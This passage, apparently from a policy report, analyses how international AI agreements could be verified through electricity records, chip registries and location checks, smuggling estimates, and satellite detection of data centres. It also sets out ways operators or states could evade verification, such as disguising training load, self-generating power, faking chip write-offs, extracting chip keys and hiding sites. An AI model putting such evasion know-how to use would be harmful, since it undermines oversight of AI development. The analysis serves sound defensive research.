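An H100 that draws one kilowatt and runs at 40% utilisation performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour. If all the power reaches equipment of this kind, the year's electricity permits

(87.6 × 10^6 kWh) × (1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh) = 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

PUE helps a little here. If it is 1.25, only 8 MW reaches the computing equipment and the total falls to 1.0 × 10^26.

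These are estimates for typical work. To get a firm upper limit, a verifier has to assume the most efficient computing the hardware allows. If every H100 did 8-bit arithmetic at top speed on 0.7 kilowatts, and cooling and the rest of the server used no power, 87.6 GWh would permit 9 × 10^26 FLOP, seven times the first figure. No real site would come close to that, but the verifier could safely conclude that a site full of H100s had not completed a run of 10^27 FLOP that year. The limit would be higher with newer chips, so the verifier also needs to know what hardware the site has.

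The ceiling is most useful for ruling out small sites. In the first European round, the median site used 5.4 GWh for computing. If it had been filled with H100s running at typical efficiency, it could have performed about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the year, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A verifier could therefore give low priority to more than half of the sites that reported, unless a single run had been spread across several of them. The 500-kilowatt cut-off for reporting is also sensible for AI, since a site just below it would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP at typical efficiency, though less than three months on the extreme assumptions.

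An inspector can't tell from a large site's annual energy total whether it did prohibited work. For example, three 10 MW sites might operate under a rule that bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The first serves customers all year. The second spends a little over 29 days on a run just above the limit and otherwise serves customers. The third spends the whole year on one run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. All three run at full load and report 87.6 GWh each, although the second and third broke the rule.

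### What hourly readings would add

An hourly record gives the verifier 8,760 readings a year instead of a single annual total. Customers tend to use a service more by day than at night, while a large training run can hold power near its peak for weeks. If a site's load normally swings between 6 and 10 MW and then stays at 10 MW for a month, the verifier has a reason to ask what ran that month.

She could also test the operator's answer. A week at 10 MW uses 1.7 GWh, enough for about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at typical efficiency. If the operator claims that a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP took place on this site's H100s in one week, that figure is too high even under the extreme assumptions, which give a maximum of about 1.7 × 10^25. Hourly readings would also be good evidence under an agreement to pause, because shutting down a site's chips would cause a large and lasting drop in its power use.

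A steady load is weaker evidence of training, because operators can change the shape of their demand. Tanner and colleagues report that large cloud companies already schedule work that can wait, including training, for times when power is plentiful. In a trial at an Oracle data centre, software that slowed or paused the less urgent jobs cut power use by 25% for three hours without harming the service. An operator could likewise slow a forbidden run every night to imitate the rhythm of customer demand. If the load alternated equally between 10 and 6 MW, and output fell in proportion to power, a 29-day run would take about 36 days. A week's delay is a small price for a disguise. (Telling training from inference directly may require measurements at the chip, many times a second.)

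Hourly data would not be hard to obtain for most sites. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* explains that utilities can already track a facility's total load, but not how that load divides between computing and cooling. In their letter to EIA (2026), the senators asked for hourly and peak consumption as well as the annual total.

### Power the utility does not supply

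A utility's meter records only the electricity that the utility delivers. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI built a large AI data centre called Colossus, which draws 150 MW from the grid. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reports that xAI ran 20 gas turbines there before the full grid connection was ready, and that this became known only because civil society groups paid for flyovers. It describes the turbines both as unpermitted and as running at double their permitted capacity, so its account leaves their legal status unclear. A verifier would not have found the turbines' power in the utility's records.

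The error could be large. If a site takes 50 MW from the grid and generates another 100 MW itself, a verifier who relies on the utility's figures will set the ceiling at a third of its proper level. She might then conclude that a forbidden run was impossible there, even though the site had ample power for it.

The EU's rules address this in principle by requiring the operator to measure every supply of energy to the site. But the operator reads those meters, whereas the utility's figure was useful because it came from someone else. A gas company's delivery records could replace the utility's figure, but they would give only a rough estimate because turbines differ in how much electricity they generate from the same amount of fuel. The problem is likely to grow, as seven technology companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to "build, bring, or buy" the generation their data centres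 need, and the Institute for Energy Research finds that many companies are turning to natural gas.

### Who should see the figures

Companies resist disclosure mostly because a site's energy use is commercially sensitive. Many data centres rent space and power to customers who own the servers. Such landlords told Uptime Institute that at least two very large cloud companies had instructed them to keep all data confidential where the company was the only tenant. The companies' worry is reasonable because almost all the electricity used in a single-tenant building is used on the tenant's behalf, and a competitor could use the figure to estimate the tenant's compute, just as a verifier would.

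European law gives companies some reason to doubt that their figures will stay private. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their sites, except for trade secrets, while the regulation requires the authorities to keep the data each site reports confidential. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that concern about confidentiality had compromised the second round of reporting.

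The argument for standard reporting has so far been about the grid. *Information is Power* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without good data, grid operators have to plan for the worst, which raises costs for everyone. The group wants Congress to require detailed reports to the EIA, which would publish only anonymised statistics. The Federation of American Scientists also favours mandatory reports and suggests a threshold such as 10 MW of computing equipment. That might be low enough for grid planning, but it is too high for verification, since an exempt 9 MW site could complete eleven runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

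Verifiers, unlike grid planners, need to know whose site each figure describes, but that information doesn't have to be public. In the EU scheme, officials see the named reports and the public sees only totals, which answers much of the companies' objection if they trust the officials. States would find it harder to accept this arrangement with each other, because the named reports would go to a rival government or to a body in which that government has a say.

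## Counting AI chips and tracing where they go

A verifier can work out from a site's electricity use how much it could have computed, but only if she also knows which chips it has. She could look that up in a chip inventory, a record of how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. No government has a complete one, and the closest public substitute is an estimate that Epoch AI builds largely from company accounts.

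### From the lithography machine to the server

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC uses them to make nearly all of the world's advanced logic, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the logic and feeds it data. Without this memory, the logic would be idle much of the time. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one unit, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Server makers then mount the finished chips, commonly eight to a machine or 72 to a rack, and ship them to cloud companies and other owners.

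With so few firms, inspectors could monitor the production of almost every advanced chip by visiting a handful of sites. They could also check one firm's figures against another's, because each chip model uses a fixed number of each part. An Nvidia B200, for example, contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Suppose memory companies report supplying eight million stacks for B200s in a year. The packaging plants can't have made more than a million of the chips, and if they report 900,000, an inspector can ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Some will have gone into faulty units, so the plants would have to keep records of their scrap as well.

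*How to Catch a GPU* proposes that inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Production would stop at any factory whose chips they could not follow. The paper judges that this would be enough to control new chips today, partly because governments could halt all production as a last resort. This judgement concerns technical feasibility and leaves out the legal, commercial and political obstacles to putting inspectors inside TSMC.

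The paper also argues that frontier chip factories are, for now, too large and complex to build in secret. An openly built factory in a country that refuses inspection is a more immediate problem. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. A registry that starts with Nvidia's and Google's suppliers would miss chips made by a separate Chinese supply chain, unless China also agreed to inspections.

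Most of the known leaks begin after packaging, once the chips pass to server makers, distributors and smaller cloud companies.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips a company sold by dividing its reported revenue by the average price of its products, and then allocates the chips among owners. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to help split that half among them. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google, after checking the Microsoft and Meta figures against those companies' spending on equipment and buildings. It assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google.

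CoreWeave, a large cloud company that rents out AI chips, publishes enough for a different approach. It had 53,000 chips and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. The extra 290 MW therefore served 197,000 extra chips, or 1,472 watts each. Epoch AI uses that figure for chips of the same generation, and higher ones for newer models, to turn CoreWeave's later power disclosures into chip counts. (It is higher than the 1.275 kilowatts per chip of an H100 server at full rating, because it includes networking and other equipment.)

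The dataset covers chips acquired from 2022 to the end of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* cites its total of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to a named company, another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million belonged to other owners.

These are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also quotes Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The unit matters because inspectors count physical chips. In Epoch AI's sales data for early 2022, for example, 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100s count as only 46,554 H100-equivalents.

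Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ownership doesn't show who uses the chips or which country they are in. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all of their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI released a second dataset, on chip locations, in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production. As summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

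The ownership data put the Chinese share lower, at just over 5%, but they exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates these at about 3% of the world's stock, and adding them brings the Chinese share to almost 9%. The remaining difference is small, though the datasets cover different periods and smuggled goods don't always appear correctly in customs records.

### What the untraced chips imply

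About 4.5 million H100-equivalents in these figures, including the Chinese chips, have no named owner. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes that further research could trace many of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It takes this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Even if the limit is right, it rules out very little, because a million H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours.

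Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the chips it classes as "other", but most of them are probably in ordinary use and not hidden from verifiers. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own a majority of the Nvidia chips in this category. Sovereign AI projects, which are data centres that governments outside the United States promote and companies usually own, brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla reported having 120,000 H100-equivalents.

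The remainder is also a poor upper limit, because a chip with a known buyer can still go missing. According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for the equivalent of only about 86,000. Someone tracing chips through sales records would have attributed all 136,000 to Megaspeed. Epoch AI cannot visit the largest American buyers to count their chips, so it has to assume they kept the ones attributed to them.

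The estimate can also be wrong by as many chips as a verifier is looking for. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the company found it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. This error inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, as many as *How to Catch a GPU* treats as unaccounted for. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and it is least sure of its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips.

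An error of 5% is good for an outside estimate of a whole industry, and would be small enough to show that Chinese companies own far less compute than American ones. But if an agreement limited each party to a fixed number of chips, an error of 5% in 20 million could hide a hundred clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The totals also count chips sold rather than chips in use. They leave out chips in Nvidia's inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and include some chips that have not yet been installed or have already been retired.

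### How large the leaks have been

The United States has banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though the rules have changed. Smuggling gives some idea of how well chips can be tracked after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected the known cases from indictments and press investigations. They total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted or missing by the end of 2025.

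In the largest case, a US indictment alleges that several employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. It specifically alleges that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. No court has yet ruled on most of the cases in Epoch AI's list. In a much smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, based on a plea deal. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about five and a half months.

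Other governments have also recorded leaks. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The gap is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

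Known cases are only part of the total, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. The first scales up the known diversions using the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second relies on data about sellers in China, where selling the banned chips is legal and openly advertised. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, giving about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

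The two methods give similar answers, which is mildly reassuring, but they are not fully independent because several of the same cases appear in both. Epoch AI also notes that averaging them makes the combined range narrower. Most of that range's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, examined government records from a six-month period and concluded that its own count of diverted chips almost certainly understated the true volume.

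The central estimate is only about 3% of the world's compute but roughly a third of China's, so a system that loses track of a few percent of all chips can still give a badly wrong count of one party's stock. Export controls are easier to evade than a treaty would be in one respect, because China has no duty to help enforce them. If China joined a treaty, the gray market would be illegal there too. The main concern would then be smuggling by a government, which has its own customs service and more money than any broker.

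### How a registry would follow a chip

Regulators in the countries that design and make the chips could require much better records than Epoch AI has. CNAS (2025) proposed that the US Commerce Department require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an international version, in which inspectors would establish where the chips are at one point in time, from declarations and visits or by watching the factories, and then make sure that none leaves unnoticed.

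A chip's record would start at the packaging plant, where the logic and memory first become one working device. The plant would report the chip's serial number, and the server maker would report which machine it went into. The seller and the buyer would then each report every transfer. If a seller in Singapore reported sending 500 chips and no buyer reported receiving them, the registry would show 500 chips unaccounted for, and investigators could start with the seller. When chips reach a data centre, inspectors could count them and install cameras to check whether anyone removes them.

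Nobody could inspect 20 million chips one by one, but a random sample is enough to catch large discrepancies. If a share f of an owner's registered chips is missing and inspectors pick n serial numbers at random, then

Chance of finding at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

If an owner has secretly sold 100 of 10,000 registered chips, or 1%, checking a random sample of 300 would reveal that chips are missing about 95% of the time. If the owner has sold only 10, the same sample would reveal it about one time in four. The sample size needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total, so 3,000 checks would give a 95% chance of discovering that a country with a million chips had lost a thousand.

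The formula assumes that the owner cannot move chips between buildings ahead of the inspectors, so the inspectors would have to visit several sites at once or rely on the cameras. They also need to sample in both directions, as warehouse auditors do. They can check that declared chips are present by picking serial numbers from the registry and looking for the chips, then check for undeclared ones by picking chips from the racks and looking them up in the registry. The second check only covers buildings the inspectors know about, and finding others requires satellites, power records and informants. A printed serial number is easy to copy onto a different device, so a careful inspector would want the chip itself to prove its identity.

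A single site visit is weak evidence of where chips will be later. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker arranged a $120 million order of servers with 2,400 chips. The order's size triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI nevertheless counts all 2,400 chips as diverted.

Owners could also remove working chips from the registry by falsely reporting that they had failed or been replaced. If 3% a year is a believable failure rate, an owner of 100,000 H100s could write off 3,000 of them every year and keep them running somewhere else. A registry could prevent most of this by accepting a write-off only when the owner hands over the dead chip or destroys it in front of an inspector.

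Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training may let many small sites work together as one. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that a registry still works well if a treaty's limit has to fall over time, since it tracks each chip individually whatever the limit is. However, a lower limit makes a thief's job easier, because fewer stolen chips are enough to exceed it. A registry that starts today also depends on honest declarations of the chips already sold, which outsiders can check only against estimates like Epoch AI's.

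### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip could report its own location between inspections, using a method described in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored on the chip, and sends it back. The server times the exchange, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. The random number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

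Light travels about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a verifier sends it a message, the signals have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. A suspicious verifier should use the larger figure, because some radio links run at close to the full speed of light.

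Someone cheating can add delay but cannot remove it, so a distant chip can't appear to be close. Kuala Lumpur, for example, is nearly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A slow reply is inconclusive because traffic from a nearby chip may have taken a roundabout route. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a chip in China, and that time has to include producing the chip's signature. The method also can't show that a chip is in the right building, so it would supplement a registry rather than replace inspections.

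Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the main weakness. An owner who extracted it could set up a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip working in China. They expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before states could rely on the method. New chips could have this protection built in, while older ones might need a second processor attached. A smuggler could also simply disconnect the chip from the internet, so inspectors would have to investigate chips that don't respond. Some of these inspections would involve honest owners, because chips break and some data centres stay offline for security.

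Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. As introduced, the bill would require export-controlled AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that relies partly on the delay in messages to the company's servers, and that it would come first to its Blackwell chips. Customers could choose whether to install it.

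Optional software helps owners who want to prove that their chips are where they should be, but smugglers will not install it. To address this, CNAS suggested in June 2025 that export licences depend on regular proof of location. An owner outside the United States who stopped providing that proof would then be expected to explain why.

The security objection to location checks is that any remote feature in a chip gives attackers something to exploit. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia's chief security officer replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers. But a location check doesn't need a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a number, which gives the server no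 control over the chip or access to its work. Proposals for chips that report their own workloads go much further. Location checks address the fear of remote control better than the fear of bugs, since extra software can still contain mistakes.

Scher and Thiergart point out that the chip may reveal only its general location, which limits the loss of privacy. Placing a chip within a circle 1,500 km in radius reveals far less than an inspector's visit, and a company that already publishes the addresses of its data centres gives up almost no privacy. A military owner may still object to revealing even a general location.

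Trusting the manufacturer is harder between rival states. Whoever puts the private keys into the chips could keep copies and use them to fake replies. The United States might accept Nvidia's word about chips in Malaysia, but China would have less reason to accept it about chips in Texas. China could run its own timing servers, but it would also want either to watch the factory create the keys or to have each chip generate its own in a way both sides can check.

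## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

Chips missing from a registry could be running in an undeclared data centre, which other states would have to find without its owner's help. In arms control, the methods a state can use without the other side's consent are called national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five that could work for AI: remote sensing (mainly by satellite), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

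Satellites are the natural place to start because they can photograph any country. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace, and getting electricity records usually requires a cooperative utility or espionage.

### What shows from above

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. Epoch AI looks for this cooling equipment (rectangular units with fans on top), rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. It also notes that designs vary, and that in hot, dry countries such as the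 United Arab Emirates the substation may be indoors.

A data centre is easiest to track during construction, because land clearing, foundations and steel frames change the site from month to month. Before the roof goes on, an image may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. The Federation tracked a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. A verifier could check a declared construction schedule in the same way.

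Once a building is finished, an ordinary photograph gives few signs of whether it is in use. Infrared images may help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre would stay within a narrow temperature range all day, and they think states could use both visual and infrared satellites for this purpose within a year. But they doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which should be enough to pick out single buildings. The Federation lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

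### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project turns such images into estimates of computing power. An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, then counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the heat each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

Computing power supply (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

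Number of chips = computing power supply ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The other two allow for the processors, memory and networking that share power with the AI chips.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard rates (3 gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton), that comes to

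144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures agree to within 1%.

The second formula is less certain because the image doesn't show which chips are inside. If a site supplies 100 MW to its computing equipment and uses H100s, which each need about 1.45 kW including overheads, it can power about 69,000 of them. Newer chips do far more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, 100 MW supports 84,000 or 229,000 H100-equivalents.

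When Epoch AI has no direct information about a data centre's chips, it infers their type from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened. This is reasonable for Google or Microsoft but would work badly for a hidden site, because the analyst may not know the owner or the opening date, and smuggled chips would not appear in anyone's known purchases.

Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's estimate in megawatts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI's estimates have been more accurate in practice, falling between 77% and 118% of reference values from other sources. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same values, so the test somewhat overstates its accuracy. A more cautious analysis suggests that four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

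Larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, and fans are the main feature that analysts look for. Amazon was not trying to hide anything with this design, which Epoch AI expects to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

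These figures also describe capacity, because satellite images show how many fans a site has but not how fast they turn. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average.

### What Epoch AI's catalogue covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched the catalogue with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world's total at the time. *How to Catch a GPU* still cited the outdated 15% figure in July 2026. The catalogue now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power supply for computing, and Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

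We can infer little from that figure about how many hidden sites a satellite search would find, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from the news, a company announcement or another database, and then uses images to measure it. For example, *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Analysts searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts sometimes find other sites during a search. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

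The sites in the catalogue are also very big, averaging about 157 MW each. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could together provide significant compute.

### Clymer's image classifier

Searching a whole country would require software that can recognise a data centre without a tip. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to do this, and *How to Catch a GPU* reports its results. The classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

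The classifier missed these sites, which were the only ones in the sample below 10 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that range. At about one kilowatt per H100, that range corresponds to sites with 3,200 to 10,000 chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* does not give the size of the sample behind the perfect score. If the sample had only 20 large sites, a classifier that misses one large site in seven on average would still have found them all about one time in twenty. The paper also does not give the false alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary building in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a national scan of a million buildings. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection mostly conceptual so far, because of the training images it would need and the difficulty of telling data centres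 from other industrial sites.

### Why smaller sites look like ordinary buildings

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten work out what smaller and smaller data centres look like from outside, using the same round figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 MW. The Federation calls sites of this class hyperscale, and they have large halls, a substation and long rows of cooling equipment. The table shows which of these features remain at smaller sizes.

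| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Ordinary US commercial buildings with that type of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m²; 43% of larger ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | 3% of all buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of all buildings, with 58% of floor space |

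A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are much more common on buildings at least nine times that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a group of large towers beside such a small building is an anomaly worth investigating. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers look like those on a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits in a 12-metre container with air conditioning like that commonly seen on shops.

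Detection gets much harder between the first two rows because the smaller site needs no more cooling than a large office block. The percentages alone do not show this, since both rows contain a figure of 3% and the 3% with cooling towers includes small rooftop models. The larger site stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. By a common rule of thumb, an office needs around 100 watts of cooling per square metre, so one megawatt is normal for an office block of 10,000 square metres. A data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents could occupy part of such a block without looking odd. Ten megawatts would be normal only for a building of 100,000 square metres, and few buildings are that large.

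Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets sharply worse below that. They caution that this number rests on a single analysis, by Clymer, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest site that anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

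The limit is also set by heat, so the number of chips it corresponds to will rise as chips become more efficient. At the ratio Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement that relied on satellites to find any site above 10,000 H100-equivalents would by then need them to detect sites of less than 5 MW, a range in which Clymer's classifier has no successes.

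### Why steady power demand is weak evidence

A verifier with access to a utility's records could look for large customers with the flat, round-the-clock demand of a long training run, but many customers would fit that description.

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, and several hundred data centres are that large. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 MW (a 70% range), and thought this was probably an undercount because it missed many in China and many that companies run for themselves. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run continuously. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match because they are also buildings full of specialised chips that run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States with an estimated 10,275 MW between them,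 an average of 75 MW each. By power alone, the average mine would be indistinguishable from a site with 75,000 H100s.

A hidden data centre drawing 1 MW can resemble a cold-storage warehouse, a telephone exchange, a large hospital or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. One drawing 0.1 MW is among 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and the United States alone has millions of commercial electricity customers of similar size.

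The test can also miss a site that generates its own power or whose power use rises and falls with its customers' daily activity. Wasil and colleagues expect rough energy measurements to catch only large violations.

Power records are more useful when combined with images. Suppose a region has a million commercial buildings and 30,000 of them (3%) have central chillers. If one in twenty of those also has flat demand, 1,500 candidates remain. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two sources as independent. This is true for missed data centres, because a disguised building may still draw an odd amount of power, but less true for false alarms. Hospitals tend to have both large chillers and steady demand, so the real list would probably be longer than 1,500.

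### When the owner hides the site

All of these results come from data centres that nobody had tried to conceal. A state that breaks a treaty would probably try to hide its data centres by building underground, disguising the cooling or making the site look like another kind of industry. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, though they consider the upper end of that range difficult to hide.

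This is an expert judgement, and Koopmanschap and Barten call the question under-investigated. One could test the judgement by asking one team to disguise a data centre and another to find it. Wasil and colleagues recommend such exercises for verification methods in general. They also point to the START nuclear treaties as a model for commitments not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Under such a commitment, deliberately disguising a data centre would be a violation even if its chips did nothing forbidden.

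Intelligence agencies have other tools, though they are less useful for finding unknown sites. The distinctive network traffic of a training run stays inside the building, and the site's traffic with the internet is modest and easy to mistake for something else. Sensors can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions, even from underground, but only from nearby, so an agency must already suspect a site to use them. The Institute for Progress wants American agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute unilaterally. If they succeed, they will probably keep secret the size of the smallest site they can detect, so an owner won't know how small a site must be to escape detection.

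Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if chip tracking worked, searches for undeclared data centres would be needed only when an agreement begins, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards. The chips already there would gradually fail or become outdated.

### Informants, purchase records and inspections

People who work at a hidden site know things that satellites can't see, including what the chips are for. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among their main layers of verification and treat satellite images as a supplement. They consider the programmes simple and nearly ready to use, but are uncertain how well they would work, because that depends heavily on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

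The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about a site. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, 200 people would produce at least one report 87% of the time, and 20 people would do so only 18% of the time. Small sites need fewer staff, so they are harder to detect through reports as well as images. A government could lower the odds of a report further by choosing people it trusts.

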